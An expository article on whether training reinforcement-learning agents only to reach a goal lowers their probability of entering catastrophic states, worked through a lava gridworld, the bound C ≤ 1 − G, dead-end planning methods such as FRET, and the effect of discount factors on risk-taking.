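# Does goal-directed reinforcement learning lower the probability of catastrophic states?

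## What goal-directed learning and catastrophic states are

Reinforcement learning trains a program (the agent) by trial and error. The agent chooses actions in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In goal-directed reinforcement learning, the reward marks arrival at one or more specified states, such as a robot reaching its charging point. Many environments also contain states that the agent must not enter, and the usual remedy is to penalise entering them or limit how often the agent may do so. If entering a bad state makes the goal unreachable, a simpler remedy may be to train the agent only to reach the goal, since this already gives it an incentive to avoid that state. Whether this makes the agent safer depends a good deal on how one defines a goal, a catastrophe and safety.

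### A gridworld with lava

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

A small gridworld with nine cells, in three rows of three, has all of these parts. The bottom row has the start on the left, a lava cell in the middle and the goal on the right. The other six cells are empty. At each step the agent picks up, down, left or right. The floor slopes, so with probability 0.1 (the slip probability) the agent slides one cell down regardless of its choice. Otherwise it moves in the direction it picked. A move into the outer wall leaves it in place. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1,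 and every other step gives 0. The episode (one run of the task) ends when the agent enters the goal or the lava.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. One policy takes the short route: up one cell, right twice, then down into the goal. Early slips only delay the agent, and a slip on the last move still takes it to the goal. But a slip in the cell directly above the lava is fatal, so this policy ends in the lava with probability 0.1 and at the goal with probability 0.9. Another policy takes the long route, climbing to the top row before crossing. On this route, a slip in the middle column drops the agent to the cell above the lava, and it enters the lava only if it slips again there. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability of reaching the goal is 0.99.

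The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward once for each step of delay. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. With γ = 0.9 and no slips, the goal adds 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 to the return on the short route, which arrives on the fourth move, and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 on the long route, which arrives on the sixth.

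Grids like this are standard in safety research. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a suite of them with the same four moves, a goal worth 50 points, a 1-point penalty per step and a limit of 100 steps. They defended the simple grids as a minimal check, arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves in one is unlikely to behave well where safety matters. Researchers now test language models in similar grids. In one failed episode from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), the model moved up after reasoning that it was directly beneath the gap to the right of the lava, but it was still beneath a lava tile.

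### Reaching a goal and maximising reward

Goal-directed reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error a way of acting that reaches a specified state or set of states. The usage is fairly old. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, analysed how the difficulty of such tasks depends on the shape of the state space. (Psychologists use "goal-directed" for model-based behaviour, which draws on knowledge of what actions lead to, as opposed to habit; *Motivational control of habits*, a brain-imaging study, follows that convention.)

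A method is goal-conditioned when the policy takes the goal as an input, so that one agent can pursue many goals. According to the survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022), the typical reward is 1 if a step brings the agent within a small distance of the goal and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected discounted return, averaged over the goals that the agent may receive. Other designers add a small penalty for every step that does not reach the goal. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this set-up a "goal MDP" or "shortest-path MDP".

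All of these are reward-maximisation problems, but not every reward-maximisation problem is goal-directed, and the difference matters a lot for safety. Suppose the gridworld gave a reward of 1 for each visit to the cell above the lava and nothing for reaching the goal. The best policy would be to move back and forth between that cell and the one above it for as long as possible. Each time the agent left the cell, it would have a 0.1 chance of entering the lava, so the probability of having ended there would be 0.65 after ten visits and would approach 1 in the long run. Entering the lava would end this agent's future reward, just as it prevents a goal-seeking agent from reaching the goal, but this agent would keep taking the risk because its task has no end point.

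*CostNet* (2022) presents goal-directed learning as a way to avoid designing a reward by hand. The agent learns a distance between states and uses that distance as its own reward signal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that reward signals and value functions cannot fully express every meaningful goal. Reaching a given state is one of the goals that are easy to express this way.

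A goal-directed task has to define what counts as reaching the goal. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures success as the probability that the agent enters the goal region at least once during an episode, whatever it does afterwards. This measure suits a delivery but not balancing a pole, the example in *A tale of two goals* (2025), because the pole has to stay upright until the episode ends.

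### Risk as the probability of entering a bad state

A catastrophic state is a state that somebody has designated as one the agent must not enter. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, called such states fatal and defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering one. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, called them error states and wrote the definition out. For a policy π, a starting state x and a set Φ of error states,

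$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(\exists i:\ x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x),$$

where $x_0, x_1, \dots$ is the sequence of states that the policy produces. In the gridworld ρ is 0.1 for the short route and 0.01 for the long one.

Error states in this model end the episode, which makes the risk easy to learn. If the penalty is 1 when an episode ends in an error state and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, then each episode's total penalty is either 0 or 1, and the average total is exactly the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) relies on the same identity. The identity does not hold with discounting. With γ = 0.9, a failure twenty steps away counts for about 0.12 of a failure now, so a discounted risk can understate the real one but never overstate it.

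Geibel and Wysotzki argued for keeping risk separate from reward. In their example, a chemical plant may explode if its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to combine yield with the harm from an explosion that could kill people in one number. They also objected that although a large negative reward for error states will generally lead an optimal policy to avoid them, the designer still does not know how likely failure is. Their algorithm therefore maximises the return while trying to keep the risk below a threshold that the user picks.

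Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning defined risk as the variance of the return or its worst outcomes, not as the probability of reaching a catastrophic state. A policy that is certain to reach such a state can have a lower variance than one that usually avoids it. For example, a gridworld policy that always moves right from the start enters the lava and earns 0 every time, so its return has no variance. The short route succeeds 90% of the time, and its return has an undiscounted variance of 0.09.

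Geibel and Wysotzki encountered a real case of this. Their agent controlled the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The reward depended only on keeping the outflow near 0.8, while an error state was a tank level outside its permitted range. A policy that always chooses 0.8 earns a perfect return in every run, even though it does not depend on the tank level. A risk-averse algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch, which is based on the variability of the return, found that policy, and changing its risk setting made no difference.

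### Three kinds of catastrophe

Some catastrophes end the task, such as entering lava or, in many locomotion experiments, a robot's fall. The damage need not be to the agent. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) classifies any terminal state that injures the agent, the learning system or external entities as an error state. Training an agent to reach a goal gives it an obvious reason to avoid these catastrophes, because one that occurs before the goal is a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal.

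An agent can leave other catastrophic states. *Trial without Error* (2017) defined a catastrophe in the video game Pong as the paddle going close to the bottom of the screen. This isn't a bad outcome in ordinary Pong, and a paddle that goes there can come back and win the point. The common tool for such cases is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. It assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour and limits the expected total cost, which is not a probability. If each visit to a catastrophic state has a cost of 1, an expected cost of 0.5 could mean one visit in half of all episodes or ten visits in a twentieth of them. To get the probability of a catastrophe, one has to count only the first visit in each episode.

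Kushwaha and colleagues also note that a designer can enforce a constraint at every step by sending each violation to an absorbing failure state (one that the agent never leaves) with a heavy penalty. A catastrophe after which the agent could still have reached its goal then prevents it from doing so. How much safety comes from goal-seeking therefore depends partly on how the designer sets up the environment.

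The remaining kind of catastrophic state harms others but lets the agent carry on, so the goal alone gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries a box across a room and breaks a vase in its path. *Trial without Error* defines shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders as a catastrophe, though the game continues afterward. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses some grids where water tiles end the episode and others where breaking a vase does not.

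It can also be unclear where a catastrophe begins. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a robot that has stumbled past recovery but is not yet on the ground still counts as safe under the usual engineering definition. The paper calls such a state unviable. Whether it is counted as safe or catastrophic affects the catastrophe probability only when the period measured ends before the robot hits the ground.

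### Safer than what, for how long, and when

The gridworld gives very different answers depending on the comparison. The figures below run from the start cell with no time limit.

| Policy | Goal probability | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Short route | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Every move at random | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Paid for visits to the cell above the lava | 0 | 1 |
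| Pushes against the left wall forever | 0 | 0 |

Either route to the goal is a huge improvement on random behaviour, but only because lava is easy to blunder into. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies environments where, under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there. A coding agent acting at random on an energy grid's software would need real skill to get a change accepted, let alone to cause substantial harm. The paper defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold on what the designer truly values, whereas Geibel defines it as entry into a listed state. The warning still carries over to Geibel's setting: beating a random policy shows little where random policies are harmless.

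A second comparison is with an agent that maximises some general reward, like the one that shuttles above the lava. The result then depends heavily on the choice of reward, and it is easy to choose one that makes the agent reckless.

The hardest comparison is with a penalty-trained agent, which receives the goal reward and also a negative reward for entering a catastrophic state. In the gridworld without discounting, the goal reward alone leads the agent to take the long route, so a penalty of 1 for lava doesn't change the route. Experiments often cannot separate the two effects because they give both rewards at once. For example, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) gave their agents +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep avoiding catastrophic states.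 In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) argue that a typical deep-learning agent stops avoiding penalised states once the bad episodes have dropped out of its stored experience.

Geibel and Wysotzki provide a cleaner case, a 6×6 grid with a reward of 1 at either of two goals and 0 everywhere else. Eleven error states lay along two edges, and the slip probability was 0.21. They compared the policy that maximized value (γ = 0.9), and so sought only the goals, with the policy that minimized risk. The minimum-risk policy kept the probability of failure below 0.13 from all 25 non-error cells, and the maximum-value policy did so from 23 of them. The two policies were close by this measure, but the result comes from one small grid with goals and error states placed by hand.

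The measurement period matters as much as the comparison. The shuttling agent has a catastrophe probability of 0.1 after one visit and 0.65 after ten, so a short test would understate its risk. Failures can also follow arrival. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows simulated robots that reach the goal and then fall or collide moments later. Over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, it reports the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal, the time it spends there, and the time until it fails. A study that stops measuring at arrival misses these failures, and the gridworld used as the running example cannot show them because of how it is built.

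The probability of catastrophic states also depends on which period is counted. Leike and colleagues ask for safety during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation, and Kushwaha and colleagues include both in their definition of safe reinforcement learning. Training failures in a simulator do little harm, so Kenton and colleagues counted only what happened in grids that the agent had not seen before. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering lava as an unacceptable one. After training on 1,000 grids, standard agents still entered the lava in unseen ones.

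The question is whether an agent trained to reach a goal, with no reward or penalty attached to the catastrophic states themselves, is less likely to enter one than a random policy, a policy trained on some other stated reward, or a policy trained on the same goal plus a failure penalty. The environment, starting state, set of catastrophic states and time period are the same in each comparison, and the period includes any time after the agent reaches the goal. Entries during training and entries in use are counted separately.

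## Why a higher chance of reaching the goal limits the chance of catastrophe

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that catastrophic states are absorbing, so an agent that enters one never leaves, and that the task ends when the agent reaches the goal. Then no run can contain both events. Every run reaches the goal, enters a catastrophic state, or does neither. Write G, C and N for the probabilities of these outcomes under some policy. They add up to 1, so

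$$C = 1 - G - N \le 1 - G.$$

A policy that reaches the goal in 99% of runs enters a catastrophic state in at most 1% of them. In the lava gridworld, the long route is exactly at this limit, with a goal probability of 0.99 and a catastrophe probability of 0.01, because every run along it ends in the goal or the lava. A policy that pushes against the left wall forever has a goal probability of 0, so the bound allows any catastrophe probability up to 1, although the true probability is 0.

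The bound holds for any policy, regardless of how it was produced. It covers even catastrophes that the designer never thought of, as long as they permanently stop the agent. A failure penalty cannot do this, because someone has to decide in advance which states to penalise.

The bound treats every missed goal as a possible catastrophe, so it is weak against rare disasters. For the bound to guarantee fewer than one catastrophe in a million runs, the policy would have to miss its goal less than once in a million runs, counting misses from any cause, such as a flat battery or a locked door.

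How loose the bound is depends on N, which some experiments report. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an 8-by-8 frozen lake grid where the agent earns 1 at the goal, −1 in a hole, and 0 if it reaches neither within 200 steps. *TASC* (2026), a study of service robots in crowds, gives separate rates for success, hitting a pedestrian, hitting a wall, and running out of time, which is the usual proxy for a robot freezing. The success rate alone would not distinguish robots that froze from those that hit someone.

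### When training must reduce the risk

Suppose that an old policy enters a catastrophic state with probability $C_{old}$, and that training produces a new policy with goal probability $G_{new}$. The new policy's catastrophe probability is at most $1 - G_{new}$, so it must be lower than the old one whenever

$$G_{new} > 1 - C_{old}.$$

If a random policy fails in 50% of runs and a trained policy reaches the goal in 90%, the trained policy fails in at most 10%. That is at least a fivefold reduction, and establishing it doesn't require counting the trained policy's failures.

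It is easy to mistake this condition for a weaker one, namely that the success rate went up. Suppose the old policy reached the goal in 20% of runs, failed in 10% and wandered about harmlessly in the other 70%. A new policy that reaches the goal in 60% of runs and fails in 40% is three times as successful and four times as dangerous. Subtracting one policy's probabilities from the other's gives the exact relation:

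$$C_{old} - C_{new} = (G_{new} - G_{old}) - (N_{old} - N_{new}).$$

Catastrophe becomes less likely only if the chance of success rises by more than the chance of harmless failure falls. Here, training reduced harmless failure by 70 percentage points but increased success by only 40, so catastrophe became 30 points more likely.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on what the old policy did when it missed the goal. In the lava gridworld, the random policy has a catastrophe probability of 0.91, so any policy that reaches the goal more than 9% of the time must be safer. The untrained humanoid robot that Marklund and colleagues describe never causes a catastrophe in their sense, so $C_{old}$ is 0. The bound cannot show that a new policy is safer than this robot, because the new policy's goal probability would have to exceed 1. If an existing controller works fairly well and fails once in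 10,000 runs, a learned replacement has to succeed in more than 99.99% of runs before the bound guarantees any improvement. The replacement may be safer at a lower success rate, but someone would have to measure its failures to find out.

### A policy that succeeds more and fails more

The bound limits a policy's chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't show which of two policies has the lower chance. For example, suppose a delivery robot has to cross a busy road. Policy A crosses at the first plausible gap in the traffic. Policy B waits for a wide gap, and on days when none comes, the robot stays at the kerb until its shift ends.

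| Policy | Goal | Catastrophe | Harmless stalling | Most catastrophe the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

An agent that maximises the probability of reaching the goal prefers A to B. A's chance of success is five percentage points higher, but its robot is also five times as likely to be run over by a car, an increase of eight percentage points. Anyone who compared only success rates would make the same mistake, because the bound allows B more failures than A.

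There is evidence that real controllers can differ in the way A and B do. *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that move through indoor spaces shared with pedestrians. A learned policy reached its destination in 76.7% of trials and collided in 13.3%. A conventional planner, which simulates many short candidate paths before each move, arrived in 35.6% and ran out of time in 61.1%, which leaves about 3.3% for collisions. The learned policy arrived more than twice as often and collided about four times as often. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeking the goal, because training combined a reward of 60 for arriving with penalties of 100 for a collision and 40 for running out of time.

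Maximising the probability of reaching the goal also minimises the probability of catastrophe when every run that misses the goal ends in catastrophe. N is then 0 for every policy, so C equals 1 − G. The two aims also coincide if N has the same value under every policy. Either condition must hold for all the policies the agent could have chosen. In the table, N is 0 for A, but A is still not the safer choice because the agent could have chosen B.

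### Dead ends and the best achievable goal probability

Researchers in automated planning met the same problem while trying to fix their standard model, the stochastic shortest path problem. In that model, an agent tries to reach a goal with the lowest average total penalty. The model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, which rules out dead ends. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) objected in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that this assumption excludes catastrophic events, such as an airplane crashing after it flies into a storm, and worked out what the agent should aim for when dead ends exist.

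They build partly on a problem called MAXPROB, where the aim is to find the policy with the highest probability of ever reaching the goal, ignoring action costs. $P^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that policy π reaches the goal from state s, and $P^*(s)$ is the highest such probability over all policies. A dead end is a state with $P^*(s) = 0$.

Dead ends are avoidable if at least one policy reaches the goal from the starting state with probability 1. In this case, which is the best one for goal-directed training, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal never enters a dead end, including an absorbing catastrophe. Dead ends are unavoidable if every policy has some chance of missing the goal. The lava in the gridworld is unavoidable by this definition, since the highest probability of reaching the goal from the start is 0.99. The term is a little misleading, because an agent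 can avoid the lava for certain by pushing against the wall, though it then makes no serious attempt at the goal.

Kolobov and colleagues interpret $1 - P^*(s)$ as the smallest probability, over all policies, of running into a dead end from s. This is correct only if a run cannot go on forever without reaching the goal or a dead end. In the gridworld, $1 - P^*(s)$ is 0.01, but the policy that pushes against the wall has a probability of 0 of running into a dead end.

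A narrower version holds for a problem with finitely many states and a fixed policy that has the highest possible goal probability from every state. While the goal is reachable, this policy's chance of reaching it stays above some fixed positive number, so with probability 1 each run eventually reaches the goal or a dead end. $1 - P^*$ is therefore exactly the policy's probability of reaching a dead end. An agent that maximises goal probability keeps pursuing the goal while it is reachable. It forgoes any safety that policy B gains by waiting at the kerb, unless waiting too long itself puts the goal out of reach.

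Kolobov and colleagues illustrate unavoidable dead ends with climbers planning an ascent of Mount Everest. Every plan carries some risk of death. If death has an infinite cost, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so the climbers can't use expected cost to choose between plans. Kolobov and colleagues therefore rank plans by the probability of reaching the summit, and use the expected cost of the successful climbs only to break ties. They treat this as equivalent to minimising the chance of a lethal accident.

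For real climbers, maximizing the chance of reaching the summit isn't equivalent to minimizing the chance of dying, because they can turn back. A party that goes home at the first sign of a storm misses its goal, but everyone survives. Like policy B, a rule of turning back early probably lowers both the chance of reaching the summit and the chance of dying. The two aims would be equivalent only if dying were the only way to miss the summit.

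Later work has mostly addressed the opposite problem, excessive caution. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, argues that policies with the highest goal probability may be too conservative, because they accept any cost for a slightly better chance of success. Otsubo instead chooses the policy with the lowest cost among those that miss the goal with probability at most ε. Since every catastrophe counts as a missed goal, the probability of catastrophe is also at most ε. But this rule can exclude the safer policy. With ε = 0.10, it allows A but excludes B, which is safer but misses the goal 15% of the time.

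### Why loops mislead the calculation

All this assumes that the agent can find a policy with a high goal probability and knows what that probability is. The textbook method is value iteration. The best goal probability satisfies

$$P^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, P^*(s'),$$

where $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and where $P^*$ is 1 at the goal. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state, replaces each guess with the right-hand side, and repeats. In an ordinary shortest-path problem, where every step costs something, any starting guess leads to the right answer. With goal probabilities this breaks down, because an agent can go round in a loop without paying anything.

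The problem appears in the gridworld when every cell except the lava starts with an optimistic value of 1. Updates soon lower the cell above the lava to 0.90 and the one above that to 0.99, which are their true values. The left column stays at 1. Pushing against the left wall keeps the agent in the start cell, so that action has the same value as the start cell, and each update gives the start cell a value of 1 again instead of its true value of 0.99.

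The error can be much larger. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the true probability is 0.5 and the upper estimate stays at 1. The problem is worse for catastrophic states, because they are themselves loops in these models. If a programmer represents lava as an ordinary state with no way out and forgets to fix its value at 0, the lava keeps its initial value of 1, and stepping into it looks as good as reaching the goal.

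According to *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024), iteration from above converges to a wrong answer if and only if the problem contains end components, sets of states that the agent can keep moving around in forever. Starting from 0 everywhere except the goal avoids the overestimate because the values then approach the true probabilities from below, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains. An overestimate of G makes 1 − G too small and gives false reassurance about catastrophe, while an underestimate errs on the side of caution.

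Starting with low values gives up a practical advantage, though. Efficient planners save memory by starting with optimistic values and never examining states that look bad even with those values. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011) wanted to keep that advantage in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*. Their motivating example is shutting down a nuclear reactor. Maximising the probability of a successful shutdown means the planner doesn't have to put a number on how bad a failed one is, but it also doesn't penalise inserting the control rods and raising them again, over and over.

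FRET (Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps) runs ordinary updates until the values stop changing. It then builds a graph of all the actions that look best under those values and searches it for traps, which are groups of connected states that contain no goal and that none of these actions leave. If no other action leads out either, the trap is permanent. Its states are dead ends, and in a MAXPROB problem FRET sets their value to 0. If some action leads out, the trap is transient, and FRET gives every state in it the value of the best exit. FRET then resumes the updates.

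In the gridworld, the left column is a transient trap. Its best exit is to move right from the top cell, which is worth 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.991 under the current values. The value of every cell in the column drops to 0.991, then to 0.9901 and 0.99001 in the next two rounds, and converges to 0.99.

An agent can compute the correct probability of reaching the goal and still follow a policy that doesn't achieve it. Once the start cell has a value of 0.99, staying there by pushing against the wall also has a value of 0.99, the same as climbing. An agent that breaks the tie in favor of pushing will push forever. This harms no one, but the agent never reaches the goal. FRET avoids the problem by building the policy outward from the goal. It gives each state a best action that has some chance of leading to a state it has already dealt with, so the agent always makes progress.

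Exact answers take a lot of computing resources. With 2 gigabytes of memory for each of 15 problems from a planning competition, FRET solved the first six and value iteration solved four. Another exact method is to solve a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The version in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) first assigns a value of 0 to every state that cannot reach the target, including the lava.

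A reinforcement learner also doesn't know the transition probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues note that without them, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal goal probability after a finite number of trials. Their own algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability, halves the guess at every stage, and collapses the loops it detects. With probability 1, it eventually produces only optimal policies. On a benchmark called Dining Philosophers, it had found an optimal policy by the second stage, but its upper and lower estimates of the goal probability began to converge only around the sixteenth. An agent can therefore have an optimal policy long before anyone can accurately estimate its probability of reaching the goal, which is needed to bound the chance of catastrophe.

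If a full model of the environment exists, a model checker, which is a program that computes probabilities directly from the model, can calculate the policy's chance of reaching the goal after training. *COOL-MC* (2022) applied one to a neural-network policy trained for 100,000 episodes on a slippery frozen lake. The policy crossed the early part of the lake to one particular cell with probability 1. If it then slipped to the neighbouring cell, its chance of reaching the goal fell to 0.76, so its chance of falling into the water from there was at most 0.24. Averages over whole episodes would not have shown where on the lake this danger was.

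A time limit removes the loops. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) adds the remaining time to the state and makes both the target and the forbidden set absorbing. Every step then leads to a new state because less time remains. The probability of reaching the target before the forbidden set equals an ordinary reinforcement-learning value. Discounting also breaks ties, because a loop delays reaching the target, but it changes which policy is best.

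### Reaching a target before extinction

Control theorists put both outcomes into the definition of the problem. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, place a target set inside a safe set and call everything outside the safe set the cemetery. An aircraft has to reach its destination before it hits another aircraft or the ground. An investor wants to reach some level of wealth before falling below a minimum. If τ is the time of the first visit to the target and τ′ the time of the first visit to the cemetery, the aim is to maximise

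$$P(\tau < \tau',\ \tau < \infty).$$

The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a fixed rule that maps states to actions achieves the maximum probability. One condition is that every run ends in the target or the cemetery after finitely many steps. The maximum probability is the smallest solution to the same kind of equation that $P^*$ satisfies, so here too the larger solutions are spurious.

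If every run has to end in one place or the other, this is the case in which the two aims coincide, and Chatterjee and colleagues draw a striking consequence. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of size γ for entering the cemetery. The expected reward becomes

$$G - \gamma C = G - \gamma(1 - G) = (1 + \gamma)G - \gamma,$$

which increases with G whatever the size of the penalty. The best policy stays the same whether γ is 0 or a million. In such environments the comparison between a goal-trained agent and a penalty-trained one is a draw, at least if both find the best policy. Policies A and B fall outside this case because B can stall, and there any penalty above 0.625 makes B the better choice.

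If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the safe set outside the target, the best policy delays both reaching the target and catastrophe for as long as possible. Chatterjee and colleagues class this as a form of safety problem, but a longer safe run can come with a higher probability of catastrophe. Suppose every step outside the target carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. An agent that walks straight to a target three steps away fails about 3% of the time, while one that avoids the target to prolong the run survives for 100 steps on average but is certain to fail eventually.

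A designer can switch from one aim to the other by accident. With a reward of 1 for the target, −1 for the cemetery and 0 for every other step, the agent maximises its probability of reaching the goal. Adding 1 to every reward would change nothing in a task of fixed length. Here, however, the agent influences how long the run lasts, so it will do better by collecting 1 per step indefinitely than by entering the target for a single reward of 2. A small bonus for staying alive, which looks like a safety measure, can thus make the agent put off reaching the goal indefinitely.

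The effect also depends on where the target lies within the safe set. In one of the paper's examples, the state is a number. At each step the agent can add or subtract up to 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added. The target is the interval from −1 to 1, and the safe set runs from −3 to 3. From a state of 2, the action most likely to hit the target on the next step is to subtract 1. Compared with doing nothing, this raises the chance of hitting the target from 16% to 48% and lowers the chance of leaving the safe set on that step from 16% to 2%. The same action serves both purposes because the target is in the middle of the safe set. If the target were right beside the edge, aiming for it and moving away from danger would require different actions.

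### Dropping the assumptions

Models in this field often make catastrophes absorbing with little comment. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) defines reaching a goal and avoiding bad states as separate requirements, and assumes without loss of generality that an agent stays in any goal or bad state it enters. This assumption is harmless when each requirement is considered on its own, but a claim that connects the two depends mostly on it.

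If an agent can leave a catastrophic state, a run can contain both a catastrophe and a success. The bound then needs an extra term:

$$C \le 1 - G + P(\text{goal and catastrophe}).$$

The extra term can be large. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point without touching two pillars. An episode ended only when the arm reached the point or 100 steps had passed, so collisions did not stop it. Success rates stayed near 100% even for policies that collided in 80% of episodes, although the original bound would have limited the collision rate to almost zero. The bound holds again if only runs that reach the goal without a collision count as successes. For policies without Hao's added safety term, that success rate fell below 10% with the widest pillars, so the upper bound on the collision rate correctly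 rises above 90%.

Navigation software shows the same gap. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), agents follow written directions through simulated buildings, and between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful episodes included at least one collision. The agent with the highest success rate also had the largest share of successes with a collision. By default, the simulator lets an agent slide along whatever it hits. When the researchers made contact block movement, the share of episodes in which an agent got stuck rose from about 5% to between 43.4% and 70.5%. The share of successes with a collision fell for every agent but one, whose share barely changed. Making contact harder to escape brings the simulation closer to the absorbing case, and the results mostly changed as the argument would predict. Hitting a simulated wall is not a catastrophe, but the same arithmetic would apply to worse events.

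The problem is worse if the route to the goal passes through the catastrophe. Suppose the lava in the gridworld damaged the robot without stopping it. Moving right from the start would then take the robot through the lava and on to the goal with probability 1. The long route would also reach the goal with probability 1, but would enter the lava only 1% of the time. Goal probability would no longer distinguish the two policies, and any preference for speed would favour the route through the lava. If every route to the goal passed through the lava, C would be at least as large as G, so each increase in G would raise the minimum probability of catastrophe.

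The bound also depends on having the right value of G. Grover and colleagues describe a drone with two routes to its target, one close to some trees and the other farther away. Without wind, both routes have a goal probability of 1 and a catastrophe probability of 0, but a gust can blow a drone on the first route into a tree. Training without wind therefore doesn't favor the second route. For the bound to hold in use, goal probability has to be measured under the conditions of use.

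Finally, the task may continue after the agent reaches the goal. Suppose the agent reaches it in 90% of runs, and a fifth of those later end in catastrophe, perhaps because a robot falls over at its destination. Catastrophes before arrival are still limited to 10% of runs, but the later ones add 18%, so the total probability of catastrophe may be as high as 28%. If the agent has already collected the goal reward, that reward does nothing to reduce the 18%.

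## How discounting, step costs and penalties change which risks are worth taking

The bound on the probability of catastrophe is tightest for an agent that maximises its probability of reaching the goal, but few reinforcement learners have that objective. Most maximise a discounted return, in which a late success counts for less than an early one, or a return that includes a penalty for every step. Both objectives favour speed, so the agent will accept some risk of failure to save time. How much risk it accepts depends on settings such as the discount factor and the size of the step penalty, which have no obvious connection with safety.

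### What a detour is worth

Suppose that a risky route to the goal takes n steps and fails with probability p, and that a safe route takes d extra steps but always succeeds. The goal gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0. With a discount factor of γ, the risky route is worth $(1-p)\gamma^n$ and the safe one $\gamma^{n+d}$. The agent prefers the safe route only if

$$\gamma^d > 1 - p.$$

For example, the risky route might take 10 steps with a 5% risk of failure, and the safe route 20 steps.

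| Discount factor | Value of the risky route | Value of the safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.859 | 0.818 |
| 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

For the same two routes, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent switch from the risky route to the safe one, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 0. The switch happens at γ = $0.95^{1/10}$, or about 0.9949.

An agent will take a one-step detour to avoid a risk p only if γ > 1 − p. An agent with γ = 0.99 will therefore run any risk below 1% to save one step. For it to take a one-step detour around a one-in-a-million disaster, γ would have to be above 0.999999. Small risks also add up. If the agent with γ = 0.99 meets 100 shortcuts, each of which saves one step at a 0.9% risk, it takes all of them and fails about 60% of the time, although it could have reached the goal without any risk.

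The same thing happens in the lava gridworld. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.635 and the long route 0.553, allowing for slips. The agent therefore takes the short route, which has a 10% chance of ending in the lava, compared with 1% for the long route. The long route is better only when γ is above roughly 0.958.

Discounting has this effect only where the safer route is also slower. That may be why the value-maximising policy came close to the minimum-risk policy on Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, where γ was 0.9.

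Raising γ helps, but no single value is high enough for every problem. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that, for any two policies with different goal probabilities, some γ close enough to 1 ranks the more reliable policy higher, provided the goal reward is large enough. They also prove that for any γ fixed in advance, there is a problem in which the less reliable policy ranks higher.

### Paying by the step

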